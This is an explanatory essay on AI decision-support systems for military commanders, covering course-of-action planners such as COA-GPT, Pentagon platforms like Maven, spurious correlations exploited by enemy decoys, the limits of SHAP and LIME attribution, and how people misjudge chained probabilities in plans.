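# Explainability and shared understanding between commanders and AI decision-support systems

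## What AI decision-support systems do in a command post

A decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision. Armed forces have long given commanders mathematical models of weather, weapons and whole campaigns, and they now add AI systems that map enemy units, warn of attacks and propose plans. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, distinguish decision-support systems, in which a human uses the output to make a decision, from software that steers a missile or a drone swarm. They sort the systems' tasks into three categories (awareness, planning and execution, and prediction) and observe that products on sale tend to cover more than one.

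Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that their users cannot follow how the inputs led to the output. An analyst who doubts a label on a photograph can check it by looking at the photograph. A plan is harder to check, because nobody can compare it with the right answer before carrying it out.

### From the mission to the orders

Operation TigerClaw is a small planning problem from US Army research. A task force on the west bank of a river has to cross it, destroy seventeen enemy units on the far side and seize an objective named Lion. Four bridges cross the river. The task force has nine armour units, three mechanised infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one reconnaissance, sixteen in all.

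The commander starts with an intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired end state that subordinates must serve even when the plan fails. In TigerClaw, the end state is a friendly force on the east bank that holds Lion. A company that knows this can look for another crossing if its bridge is blocked, without waiting for new orders.

A staff turns the commander's intent into options. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the intelligence, terrain, supply and unit reports that bear on a decision, so each section handles part of the information and passes up a judgement. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean paper, divides the planning into four steps: the staff analyses the mission, develops courses of action, and analyses them by wargaming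 and simulation, and then the commander chooses one. Meanwhile, intelligence officers estimate what the enemy will probably do. Park and colleagues stress the importance of this estimate because even a well-developed manoeuvre plan may fail if it rests on a wrong forecast of the enemy.

A course of action is a candidate plan for reaching the commander's goal, with its forces, timing and routes. One course for TigerClaw might send all the armour over a single bridge, while another spreads the attack over all four. Each course must be feasible within the limits of time, space and resources, suitable for accomplishing the mission, acceptable in its balance of losses and risk against the advantage gained, and clearly different from the others. A staff has time to work out only a handful, but the fourteen ground units alone can divide themselves among the four bridges in about 268 million ways,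 not counting choices of timing or target.

Software can be used at any of the four steps. A decision-support system's planner is the part that generates and ranks courses of action, though officers also use the word for the people who do this work. The operator is the commander or staff member who uses the output.

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested their own planner on the TigerClaw scenario at the US Army's research laboratory. The operator supplied the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. Within seconds, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo returned a plan with a name, a paragraph of strategy and one order for each friendly unit. The system drew the orders as arrows on a map. The operator then corrected the plan in ordinary English, first telling both aviation units to engage the enemy's aviation. Next, the operator sent only the reconnaissance unit to the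 northern bridge and split the remaining ground force into two groups to move on the enemy's artillery. The planner followed both corrections.

The mission text did not mention the air. Goecks and Waytowich interpreted the first correction as the commander's wish for air superiority, so the software received that part of the intent only as a correction to a draft plan. Their experiment does not show how often a commander would notice such a gap, because they fixed the two corrections in advance and applied them to every plan to keep the comparison fair.

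Goecks and Waytowich then tested the plans in a modified version of *StarCraft II*, a strategy game. They generated five plans for each version of the planner and simulated each plan ten times. Even without corrections, the text-only version had a higher average score than the earlier AI methods. Corrections raised the scores and narrowed their spread. The best version came within 3.4% of the mean score of a human expert who played the same battle fifteen times with mouse and keyboard.

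It also lost more of its own units than the expert or the earlier AI methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suspect this is because each unit received one order at the start and followed it to the end, whereas the expert and the earlier methods could adjust throughout. The scoring added ten points when a unit crossed a bridge and deducted ten when a unit died, so a unit that crossed and was then lost left the total unchanged. A commander might rank two plans with equal scores very differently. The enemy held fixed positions apart from one patrolling aviation unit, so the result is a weak guide to a fight against an opponent who adapts.

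### Three kinds of planner

A search planner simulates how a battle might unfold. Starting from the present positions, it tries an order, simulates the enemy's reply, continues to an end point and scores the result. After many such runs, it recommends the plan that scored best. Staff officers do the same by hand when they wargame a few possible sequences of moves. The American company Scale AI intends its Thunderforge agents to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test courses of action (Tadross and Jonker, 2026). The source, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, is a post on the company's own blog that describes a design and reports no results. Such a planner depends on its simulator, and enemy commanders don't follow known laws the way shells do. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been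 adequately validated.

Other planners learn in advance through reinforcement learning. The program plays a battle repeatedly, earns points, and shifts its internal numbers towards the choices that earned more. This produces a policy, a rule that turns a situation directly into an order. The strongest earlier software for TigerClaw learned this way. Its training method built a graded series of practice exercises from one recorded human game, and the software needed 112,000 simulated battles to reach its best performance. A policy can react at every moment of the fight, which the single orders of COA-GPT could not. However, it learns only what the points reward, gives the operator no plan to read beforehand, and may need retraining if the terrain or the enemy's forces change.

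A language model drafts a plan as text and doesn't need to be trained on the battle in question, because the specifics go into the prompt, its written instructions. The prompt for COA-GPT describes the assistant's role, the orders a unit may receive, and a few sentences of doctrine that list six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. It also includes a template for the answer, with a field where the model must argue that its plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinct from the others. Every plan therefore comes with a justification, whether or not that justification reflects how the model produced the plan.

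This approach has spread since 2024. Goecks and Waytowich had already made a related tool for disaster relief, and the US Air Force has compared the speed of planning software with that of its own staff officers in a trial at Nellis Air Force Base. Park and colleagues propose combining the methods in a design that exists only on paper. A language model would interpret the operational plan during mission analysis, and wargaming models suited to each level of command would test the options. They add that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to assess how mature the real systems are. As a result, the best-documented planners are research prototypes, and the most important ones in 2026 are known mainly through announcements.

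### What is in use in 2026

The United States has disclosed more than most countries, and three of its programmes are relevant here, all wholly or partly under the Pentagon's AI office. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

The largest AI decision-support system in combat use is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform from Palantir that grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, told Congress in May that Maven gives everyone from the forward operator to the President one shared display, and credited it with a central part in the year's campaign against Iran (Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes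 a component that proposes which aircraft or other weapon, with which munition, to assign to each target, in effect a small course of action. Palantir maintains that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters story published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The story also reported a memo of 9 March that was to make Maven a permanent, separately funded programme by the end of September.

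Maven's user base has grown, though the official counts are inconsistent. In September, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the system had gone from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). But in May, Stanley had told Congress of a fourfold increase and "over 50 thousand users", which by Mazol's count would mean hardly any growth since January. Neither man said who counts as a user. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

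Agent Network is newer and comes closer to planning. The Pentagon launched it on 25 June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* from the Department of War (the Defense Department, renamed by executive order in 2025). MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported that officials also expect the agents to recommend courses of action. The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own.

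Some defence insiders, as well as outsiders, have doubts about AI agents. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official with no direct part in the programme described great enthusiasm for agents across the department, but thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The same article quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each fragment of text and must therefore go wrong on tasks that need more. His argument applies most strongly to a model that works alone, since an agent that passes the calculation to a simulator avoids part of this problem, though it is then exposed to the simulator's errors.

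GenAI.mil, the third programme, gives the whole department access to commercial language models. It added Google's Gemini in December 2025 and ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform may handle sensitive but unclassified material, so staff cannot enter classified war plans into it. Officials say the ChatGPT version helps with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Stanley counted 1.2 million users in May, when about 30,000 people had received training. By September, the platform had more than two million users in a single week, according to an official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

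The models behind these platforms can also change, and an operator may keep the same screen while a different model supplies the text on it. Reuters reported that Maven used Claude, a language model from Anthropic. After a dispute with the company over limits on military use, the Pentagon ordered its products off national security systems, and in August a federal judge ruled against the government.

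All of these figures are counts of people who log in. They do not measure how often commanders followed recommendations or whether those recommendations were sound.

### What the commander has to grasp

Outside the armed forces, software can also suggest which ambulance an emergency dispatcher should send or how an air traffic controller might keep two aircraft apart, and the dispatcher or controller accepts or refuses the suggestion. Probasco and colleagues list mass-casualty response among the proposed uses, and the US defence research agency DARPA has funded work on decision support for medical triage. However, most of the evidence about commanders and machine-made plans is military, and much of it comes from simulations.

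When a staff builds a plan by hand, the commander can question the officers who made it, and they remember which options they dropped and why. With an AI planner, the War on the Rocks commentary argues, the officer's job shifts from building the analysis to questioning it, and reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed is a different mental task from building one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to ask what a system is for, whether its data support its conclusions, and what the person and the machine can do as a team. Those questions help a headquarters decide whether to have the system, but not what to do with a particular plan it produces.

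Suppose that plan is the river crossing. The commander could learn in a minute that each unit will follow its first order to the end and that the simulated enemy stays at its posts. Learning how the score treats losses would take only a little longer. Nobody in the command post could read the weights of the language model, or replay 112,000 practice battles before the attack begins. The case for decision support depends on what a commander must understand about a recommendation before acting on it, which lies somewhere between knowing those few assumptions and examining all the weights and practice battles.

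## Recommendations that rest on correlations

Two things correlate when they tend to occur together. One causes the other when changing the first changes the second. Headquarters and heavy radio traffic correlate because a staff has to talk to its units, so an eavesdropper who detects the traffic can guess that a headquarters is near. But starting or stopping the traffic would not create or remove a headquarters.

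A model that learns from records picks up correlations. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Any input that improves the match gains weight, whether it causes the recorded answer, results from it or merely accompanies it in those records. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that neural networks tend to rely on whichever cue is simplest to fit. Their examples include image classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and wolves by the snow behind them, and a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Ordinary tests often miss such shortcuts because the test pictures usually come from the same collection and contain the same tags, snow and markers.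 Accuracy can drop sharply once someone uses the model elsewhere.

### Why plans are more exposed than labels

Unlike labeling a vehicle in a photograph, carrying out a plan changes the situation that the records described. Records of past decisions also omit the reasons behind them. Suppose a planner for the TigerClaw river crossing had learned from many earlier battles at the same river, in which nearly every attack over the northern bridge had succeeded. If commanders had chosen that bridge only when the enemy had left it lightly guarded, and nobody had recorded the guard, the correlation between the bridge and success would be real, but the advice to use it could still be disastrous. The records would show only what happened when other commanders had good reason to go north, and the commander needs to know what will happen if the task force goes there today. A search planner avoids part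 of this problem, provided its simulator models the causes correctly.

Better records would not remove the difficulty. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, describes command as a loop in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Each action changes the environment, and the enemy deliberately changes it too. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data and computing power often help with a puzzle, such as the type of a vehicle, but not necessarily with a mystery, such as what the enemy intends. An enemy who learns which cues a classifier depends on can make the type of a vehicle a mystery as well.

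### A radio pattern that marks command posts

In a hypothetical case, an army trains a model on intercepted radio traffic, and the model learns a pattern associated with enemy command posts. It flags 100 sites, giving each a confidence of 90%. Patrols and drones confirm that 90 are command posts and ten are not, so the model's confidence exactly matches its accuracy on these sites. A planner builds courses of action around the list.

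The enemy notices which sites the army strikes. It silences half of its posts and sets up 100 decoy transmitters that copy the pattern. The model now flags the 45 posts that still transmit, the ten old false alarms and the 100 decoys, 155 sites in all. Only 45 of these (29%) are real posts, and the model no longer flags the 45 silenced posts. The model still assigns 90% confidence to every site, because it calculates confidence from the intercepted signal and from weights fixed in training, and the new tactic has changed neither.

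*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally divides a model's inputs into core features and spurious ones. For a given true answer, a core feature has the same distribution in training and in use, and a spurious feature does not. By that definition, the radio pattern became spurious only when the enemy halved the share of posts that transmit it and added 100 other sites that do. A careful reading of the training records could not have shown in advance that this would happen, because the records were accurate.

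Real armies have reason to make both moves. In *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts*, Lynch (2026) argues that Russian forces would destroy one of the US Army's large tented headquarters before its crew had finished laying the cable, and that command posts should be in cities or underground. In *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, Trevithick (2026) reports that deception is becoming a main task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. Colonel Timothy Price, commander of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment, has described ground robots with decoy emitters that would draw the enemy's attention to a false point of attack. The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors* notes that this is a concept, not a programme or a product.

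The evidence from Ukraine is more concrete, but it concerns deceiving people. War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* recounts a fake call for help that its author made from a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench. Within two minutes, a drone's thermal camera showed enemy soldiers leaving a bunker to search it. The author, who has since founded a company that develops decoys, says the effect on automated classifiers is proposed, not observed. The fall from 90% to 29% is therefore an illustrative calculation, and nobody has published a measured rate from a battlefield.

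### What feature attribution would show

Feature attribution is a common way to explain a single output of an opaque model. It gives each input a score for how far that input moved the output. In the widely used method SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between this output and a baseline, usually the model's average output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the formula, in which f(x) is the output for case x and each Φ is the score of one input:

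f(x) = baseline + Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_d

Suppose the radio model has only two inputs, the pattern and the distance to a road, and its average output over all sites is 20%. For one site beside a road, its output is 90%. SHAP divides the 70-point difference between the two inputs. To find the output without one input, the software replaces that input's value with values from other sites and averages the results. The output is 70% with only the pattern kept and 30% with only the road distance kept.

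The pattern therefore adds 50 points if the software restores it first (from 20 to 70) and 60 points if it restores it second (from 30 to 90). Its score is the average, 55. The road distance adds 10 or 20 points, so its score is 15. The baseline of 20 and the two scores add up to 90. With 20 inputs there would be more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them. Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

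From these scores, an intelligence officer could see that the list of targets depends mainly on one cue and that the enemy controls it. The officer could then ask for drone pictures or a second kind of signal before anyone planned a strike.

The scores would not expose the deception. A decoy beside a road gives the model the same inputs as a real post, so its scores would also be 55 and 15. The silenced posts would no longer be on the list, and nobody asks for an explanation of a site the model has not flagged. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows a similar blind spot in image classification. A classifier had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training images, and it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A standard heat map of a misclassified sheep could not highlight the patch, because the picture did not contain it. The researchers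 found the shortcut by tracing the error back to the training images.

The radio's score of 55 points describes the model, but an officer could misread it as the effect of the radio on the chance that a headquarters is there. A strike on the antenna would sharply lower the model's output for that site and might leave the staff unharmed a kilometre away. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe the same gap in civilian projects, where engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and the decision-makers want to know what a feasible intervention would change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. The scores have a causal meaning only under assumptions that researchers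 rarely state. They also depend heavily on the reference. If the comparison sites all transmitted the same pattern, for example, replacing the pattern would change nothing and its score would be zero.

Explanation methods can give high scores even to inputs that have no connection with the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses suppressor variables, which a model uses to cancel noise in another input. Civilian radio traffic might be one. It does not indicate a headquarters, but a model could subtract it from the total signal to isolate the military traffic. Many popular methods would then give civilian traffic a substantial score, and an officer might mistake it for a sign of a headquarters.

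### How the scores have fared in tests

Researchers usually test attribution scores by removing or altering high-scoring inputs and measuring how much the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

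How faithfully SHAP and LIME rank a model's inputs depends heavily on the data and the model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured this on sets of models, using a scale where random scores get about zero. SHAP reached 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, where the eleven chemical inputs correlate with one another. Military inputs probably resemble the wine data more than the housing data, since radio traffic, vehicle movements and supply runs all rise together when a headquarters is busy.

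*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) found that the choice of model affected the results most. For a neural network, LIME's top three inputs had a fidelity score of 0.984 and its top 82 had 0.734, which suggests that the top three mattered. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the score was about 0.62 whether the auditors removed three inputs or 82. This is hard to interpret because the first three inputs may carry almost the whole prediction, or the test may be insensitive to the ranking.

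Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran a stricter check. They changed features inside a small language model, GPT-2 Small, and measured how its judgement of film reviews shifted. SHAP and two related methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but much more weakly with the measured effects. In the main comparison, across 116 features, SHAP's ranking by importance correlated with the effects at 0.28 or less. Rankings for single sentences had average correlations of up to 0.41, but only about 0.20 or less after excluding features that were inactive in the sentence. When several methods point to the same input, their agreement is therefore poor evidence that the input mattered.

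They also edited sentences so that they knew the right answer in advance. The methods detected the effect of added emotional wording well above chance (0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but detected deleted words barely above chance (0.52). A decoy is like an added word and a silenced post is like a deleted one, although findings from film reviews may not apply to radio intercepts.

The most favourable result comes from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026). On 100 cases with a small decision model, SHAP and LIME consistently identified influential words better than random scores or removing one word at a time. Together, the tests support using the scores as leads for an analyst to follow up. However, good results on such tests do not guarantee that people will find the scores useful. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 interactions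 between people and explanations of this type, and found that standard quality measures poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt in their decision.

### The case for correlations

The radio model found 90 command posts with only ten false alarms before the enemy reacted. An army that insisted on a causal explanation of the enemy's radio procedures might have found none of those posts. Validated models of combat are scarce in any case. Pfaff sees no clear reason to call a probabilistic answer inferior to a calculated one if the model is sophisticated enough and the data are good.

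Experienced officers rely on patterns too. In one of Pfaff's examples, they infer that enemy vehicles moving in a V formation are about to attack, because vehicles in that formation always have before. Some good judgements come without reasons that anyone else can accept. In the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant went against the accepted principles of the time by leaving his supply lines behind and crossing the Mississippi with no protected line of retreat. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not see what Grant saw, but Vicksburg fell. Pfaff concedes that the move may have been a gamble under political pressure. It is also a single case that people remember because it worked, so it cannot show how often unexplained judgements turn out well.

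Weather forecasting offers a much better test. Physics-based models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves, while AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. If learned correlations broke down outside familiar conditions, the AI models should do worst on record-breaking events. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that found this for record heat, cold and wind. Later comparisons suggest the opposite. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that AI models that forecast a range of outcomes missed far fewer heat records than the leading physics-based system. The paper attributes part of the conflict to training many earlier models to minimise squared error, which made them predict the average of the possible outcomes and so understate extremes.

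*Beyond the record* (2026) finds the same advantage across most of the variables and forecast periods it examined. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative models in most settings, even though each issues only a single forecast. So learned correlations can still be useful for forecasting conditions more extreme than the local record. However, the study of heat records does not rule out limits when models extrapolate beyond their training data, and a record temperature in one place may be ordinary somewhere else in that data.

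The weather also doesn't change in response to a forecast, whereas the enemy in the radio example changed its behaviour because the model worked, and chose the change that would do the most damage to the model's predictions. Success in predicting record heat is therefore weak evidence that a model will work against an enemy that adapts to it.

An army can respond to decoys by retraining its system. War on the Rocks suggests that a system given confirmed examples of a fake signature will learn to label it, so each trick works only for a while, probably a short one. The speed of the response depends on how quickly analysts collect confirmed decoys. Delzer and Bender tested ways of repairing image classifiers that had learned shortcuts, using few examples and a very strong false cue. Methods that used explanations generally did better than the others. The best of them adds altered copies of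 the training pictures to break the link between the cue and the answer. But many of the methods needed someone to label which examples contained the false cue, an automatic labelling tool struggled, and there were too few exceptions to the false cue to choose reliably between repaired models. An army facing a new deception would also lack labels and have few exceptions at first.

Part of the work can start earlier. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, looks at training cases where the cue is present but points to the wrong answer. In the radio example, these are the ten false alarms. If the model flags almost all of those sites and almost no sites without the pattern, it depends on the pattern, and the army can learn this before the enemy exploits it.

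After the enemy has reacted, the army would learn more from simple monitoring than from an explanation of any one site. The list would have grown from 100 sites to 155 for no obvious reason. If a drone checked 20 of them at random, the army should expect to find about 18 real posts under the old conditions and about six under the new ones. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, has urged policymakers to consider whether a system relies on statistical inference and what happens when it fails in a particular environment, according to a Military Times report on a hearing of a US congressional commission. If the radio model failed, the consequences would depend on how soon the army made the drone check.

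Some cues are also harder for an enemy to change than others. A transmitter is easy to copy, while the traffic of people, fuel and orders through a working headquarters is harder to fake or hide. Even stopping transmissions is a burden, because the post then has to send its orders by cable or courier.

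## Long chains of probabilities

To act on a list of likely targets, a force has to find a route, cross any obstacles and arrive in time, and any of these steps can fail. A planner that gives each step a probability can combine them into one probability for the whole plan, which is often far lower than that of any single step.

### The chain rule

The chain rule gives the probability that every step in a sequence succeeds. Take the probability that the first step succeeds. Multiply it by the probability that the second succeeds given that the first has, then by the probability that the third succeeds given that the first two have, and so on. In symbols, A₁ to Aₙ stand for the success of each of n steps, and the vertical bar means "given":

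P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Steps are independent if the outcome of one does not change the chances of the others. The probability that they all succeed is then the product of their separate probabilities. Twelve independent steps with a 95% chance of success each have a 54% chance of all succeeding (0.95¹²), which falls to 28% if each step has a 90% chance.

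A small error in each estimate also grows along the chain. If a planner gives each of twenty steps a 97% chance of success, the whole plan appears to have a 54% chance. If the true figure for each step is 95%, the plan succeeds only 36% of the time. Telling 97% from 95% would take several hundred trials of the same step, and few military actions have been recorded that many times. Some steps also depend on the enemy, so the calculation may multiply a well-measured breakdown rate by a guess about what an opposing commander will do.

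### When steps share a cause

Suppose a plan has two steps and each succeeds 80% of the time. In 100 attempts, each step fails 20 times. If both always fail in the same 20 attempts, the plan succeeds 80 times. If they never fail together, 40 attempts fail and the plan succeeds 60 times. It succeeds 64 times only if the steps are independent. A commander who knows only the two 80% figures cannot tell which case applies, and the range of possible success rates widens as the plan gets longer. A plan with twelve steps at 95% each could succeed anywhere from 40% to 95% of the time.

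Weather is a common reason steps fail together. Suppose a plan needs helicopters to destroy the enemy's guns and drones to guide the ground force. Four days in five are clear, and on those days each step succeeds 95% of the time. On bad days each succeeds 20% of the time. Overall, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and both succeed 73% of the time. A planner that assumed the steps were independent would put the chance of both succeeding at 64%, which is nine points too low.

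Assuming independence also makes a plan that relies on backups look safer than it is. If either the helicopters or the drones would be enough, the chance that both fail is 4% if their failures are independent, but 13% when the shared weather is included. In the TigerClaw scenario, one flood could close all four bridges, so an attack over them does not have four independent chances to cross.

The success of one step can also make another less likely to succeed. If two attacks draw on the same ammunition, the success of one may leave too little for the other, which lowers the probability that both succeed from 64% towards 60%.

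A planner who does not assume that the steps are independent needs the probability of each step given the steps before it. A plan of twelve steps that must all succeed requires twelve such figures. If the plan allows for recovery after a failure, each step needs a figure for every combination of earlier successes and failures. That makes 4,095 figures, more than any headquarters has the data to estimate. Designers can instead model a few shared causes explicitly and treat the steps as independent once those causes are fixed, as in the weather example. A search planner accounts for dependence only when it comes from causes included in its simulator.

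Modelling the weather also shows that the plan's 73% chance of success is an average over clear days, when the chance is 90%, and bad days, when it is 4%. The forecast therefore matters more to the commander than the average does.

### How people judge a chain

Most people do not multiply the probabilities in a chain of events. In 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel reported in *On the subjective probability of compound events* how people chose between bets. One bet paid out if a marble drawn from a bag that was half red came up red. Another paid out if seven draws in a row came up red from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble returned before the next draw. The first bet wins 50% of the time and the second 48%, but most people preferred the second.

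Most people also preferred the single draw to a bet on at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red marbles, although that bet wins 52% of the time. In both cases, their judgement stayed too close to the probability of drawing red once from the bag. Both errors make a plan look safer than it is. Every step has to work, as in the bet on seven red draws, and one mishap out of many is enough to make the plan fail, as in the bet on at least one red marble.

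A plan is also a story in which each event leads to the next, and this can make it seem more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, whether or not they are independent, because the suspension happens whenever both do.

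In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 58% of students thought it more probable that a man had suffered a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had suffered a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks apparently made the combination more convincing. A well-written course of action has such links throughout. For example, silencing the guns lets the armour cross, which lets it take the objective. They warned that when people judge by scenarios, a plan's success, which follows one sequence of likely steps, seems more likely than an equally probable failure that can happen in many unlikely ways.

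Later researchers have disputed how general the error is and what causes it. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that it occurs at rates of 80% or more for some events and very rarely for others. They propose that people follow probability theory but with random noise in their estimates. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018) argues that people may be judging how surprising an event is, and proves that a combination of events can be less surprising than one of them alone. By that measure the forecasters may not have been wrong, but a commander choosing between plans needs to know how often each would succeed.

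People may not overrate a plan as short as three steps, each 90% likely to succeed. Abel, Schulz and Nelson (2025), in *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions*, had 162 people estimate the chances of various three-ball draws from a jar of 90 blue balls and 10 yellow ones. Participants systematically overestimated the combinations except three blue balls, the most probable one, which has a true chance of 73%. That draw has the same structure as the three-step plan.

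Doctors have overrated the probability of sequences of only two steps. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) surveyed 215 physicians about cases in their own specialties, such as the chance that a lung nodule is cancerous and that a biopsy detects the cancer. About 78% rated the whole sequence at least as probable as one of its steps. The average estimate in each of the three groups was 13 to 20 percentage points above the product of the doctors' own estimates for the two steps. Only one doctor's estimate equaled the product.

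People may overestimate the probability of a long chain because they average the probabilities of its steps instead of multiplying them. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had students learn the share of coloured marbles in several boxes and then estimate the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. For most students who worked from memory, a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the less probable draw and 20% on the other, predicted the answers better than the product did. For two steps at 80% each, the average is 80% and the product is 64%. If people also averaged over twelve steps at 95% each, they would answer 95%, but the product is 54%.

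After practicing with a second round of sampling, the students ranked the combinations better but still overestimated them by 17 points, compared with 18 before. Beyth-Marom (1981) had already concluded in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* that people use different strategies, and a minority of the students in the marble experiments seemed to multiply the probabilities.

### What a display can show

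A display can multiply the probabilities for the commander and show how each one contributes to the result. Suppose a planner breaks the TigerClaw crossing into the five steps below. The figures are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. Multiplied together, they give the plan a 52% chance of success. The last column shows how that result changes when one step's probability varies over its plausible range and the others stay at their best estimates.

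| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range | Chance of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance finds the enemy's positions | 95% | 90–98% | 50–54% |
| The bridge is still standing | 90% | 50–95% | 29–55% |
| Aviation destroys the enemy's artillery | 90% | 85–95% | 49–55% |
| The armour crosses | 85% | 80–90% | 49–55% |
| The force takes Lion | 80% | 75–85% | 49–56% |

The attack on Lion is the weakest step, but the assumption that the bridge is standing matters most because the staff knows so little about it. A drone flight could settle the question before the attack. If the bridge is standing, the plan's chance of success rises to 58%, and if it isn't, the commander needs another plan. A display that marked only the weakest step would direct attention to the attack on Lion instead of the bridge.

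A range also helps the commander avoid reading too much into small differences. If all five estimates were five points too high, the true chance would be 39%, and if all were five points too low, it would be 69%, so a rival plan at 58% is not clearly better than this one at 52%. Simulated results need a range too. With ten simulated battles per plan, as in the COA-GPT tests, a plan that wins seven could have a long-run success rate in that simulator of about 35% to 93%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the simulator is wrong.

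Experiments have tested only parts of such a display. In Nilsson and colleagues' second experiment, 20 students judged combinations of draws while their own estimates for the single draws stayed on the screen. Another 21 students worked from memory. The average overestimate was 8 points with the display and 20 without it. In the last round, six of the 20 students with the display still rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts in more than 90% of trials, while eight did so in fewer than 10%. Showing the separate probabilities evidently helps some people, but others still make the same mistake.

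The wording of a question can matter as much as the figures on the screen. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. This fell to 31% when the students also estimated the percentage of men over 55 beforehand, and to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. Arkes and colleagues asked some obstetricians for the probabilities of two steps before the overall estimate. About 70% still made the error, compared with 75% of those who gave the overall estimate first, a difference that could easily be chance. The remedy may have worked only for the students because they were judging shares of a population, while the doctors were judging a sequence for one patient.

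These results support using a display that calculates the total itself and shows it as a count, such as "52 of 100 attempts". But the participants were students and doctors, and most of the questions involved only two events. No published experiment seems to have tested whether officers choose better plans when a display shows the weakest step, the most sensitive assumption or a range.

### Agents that work through many steps

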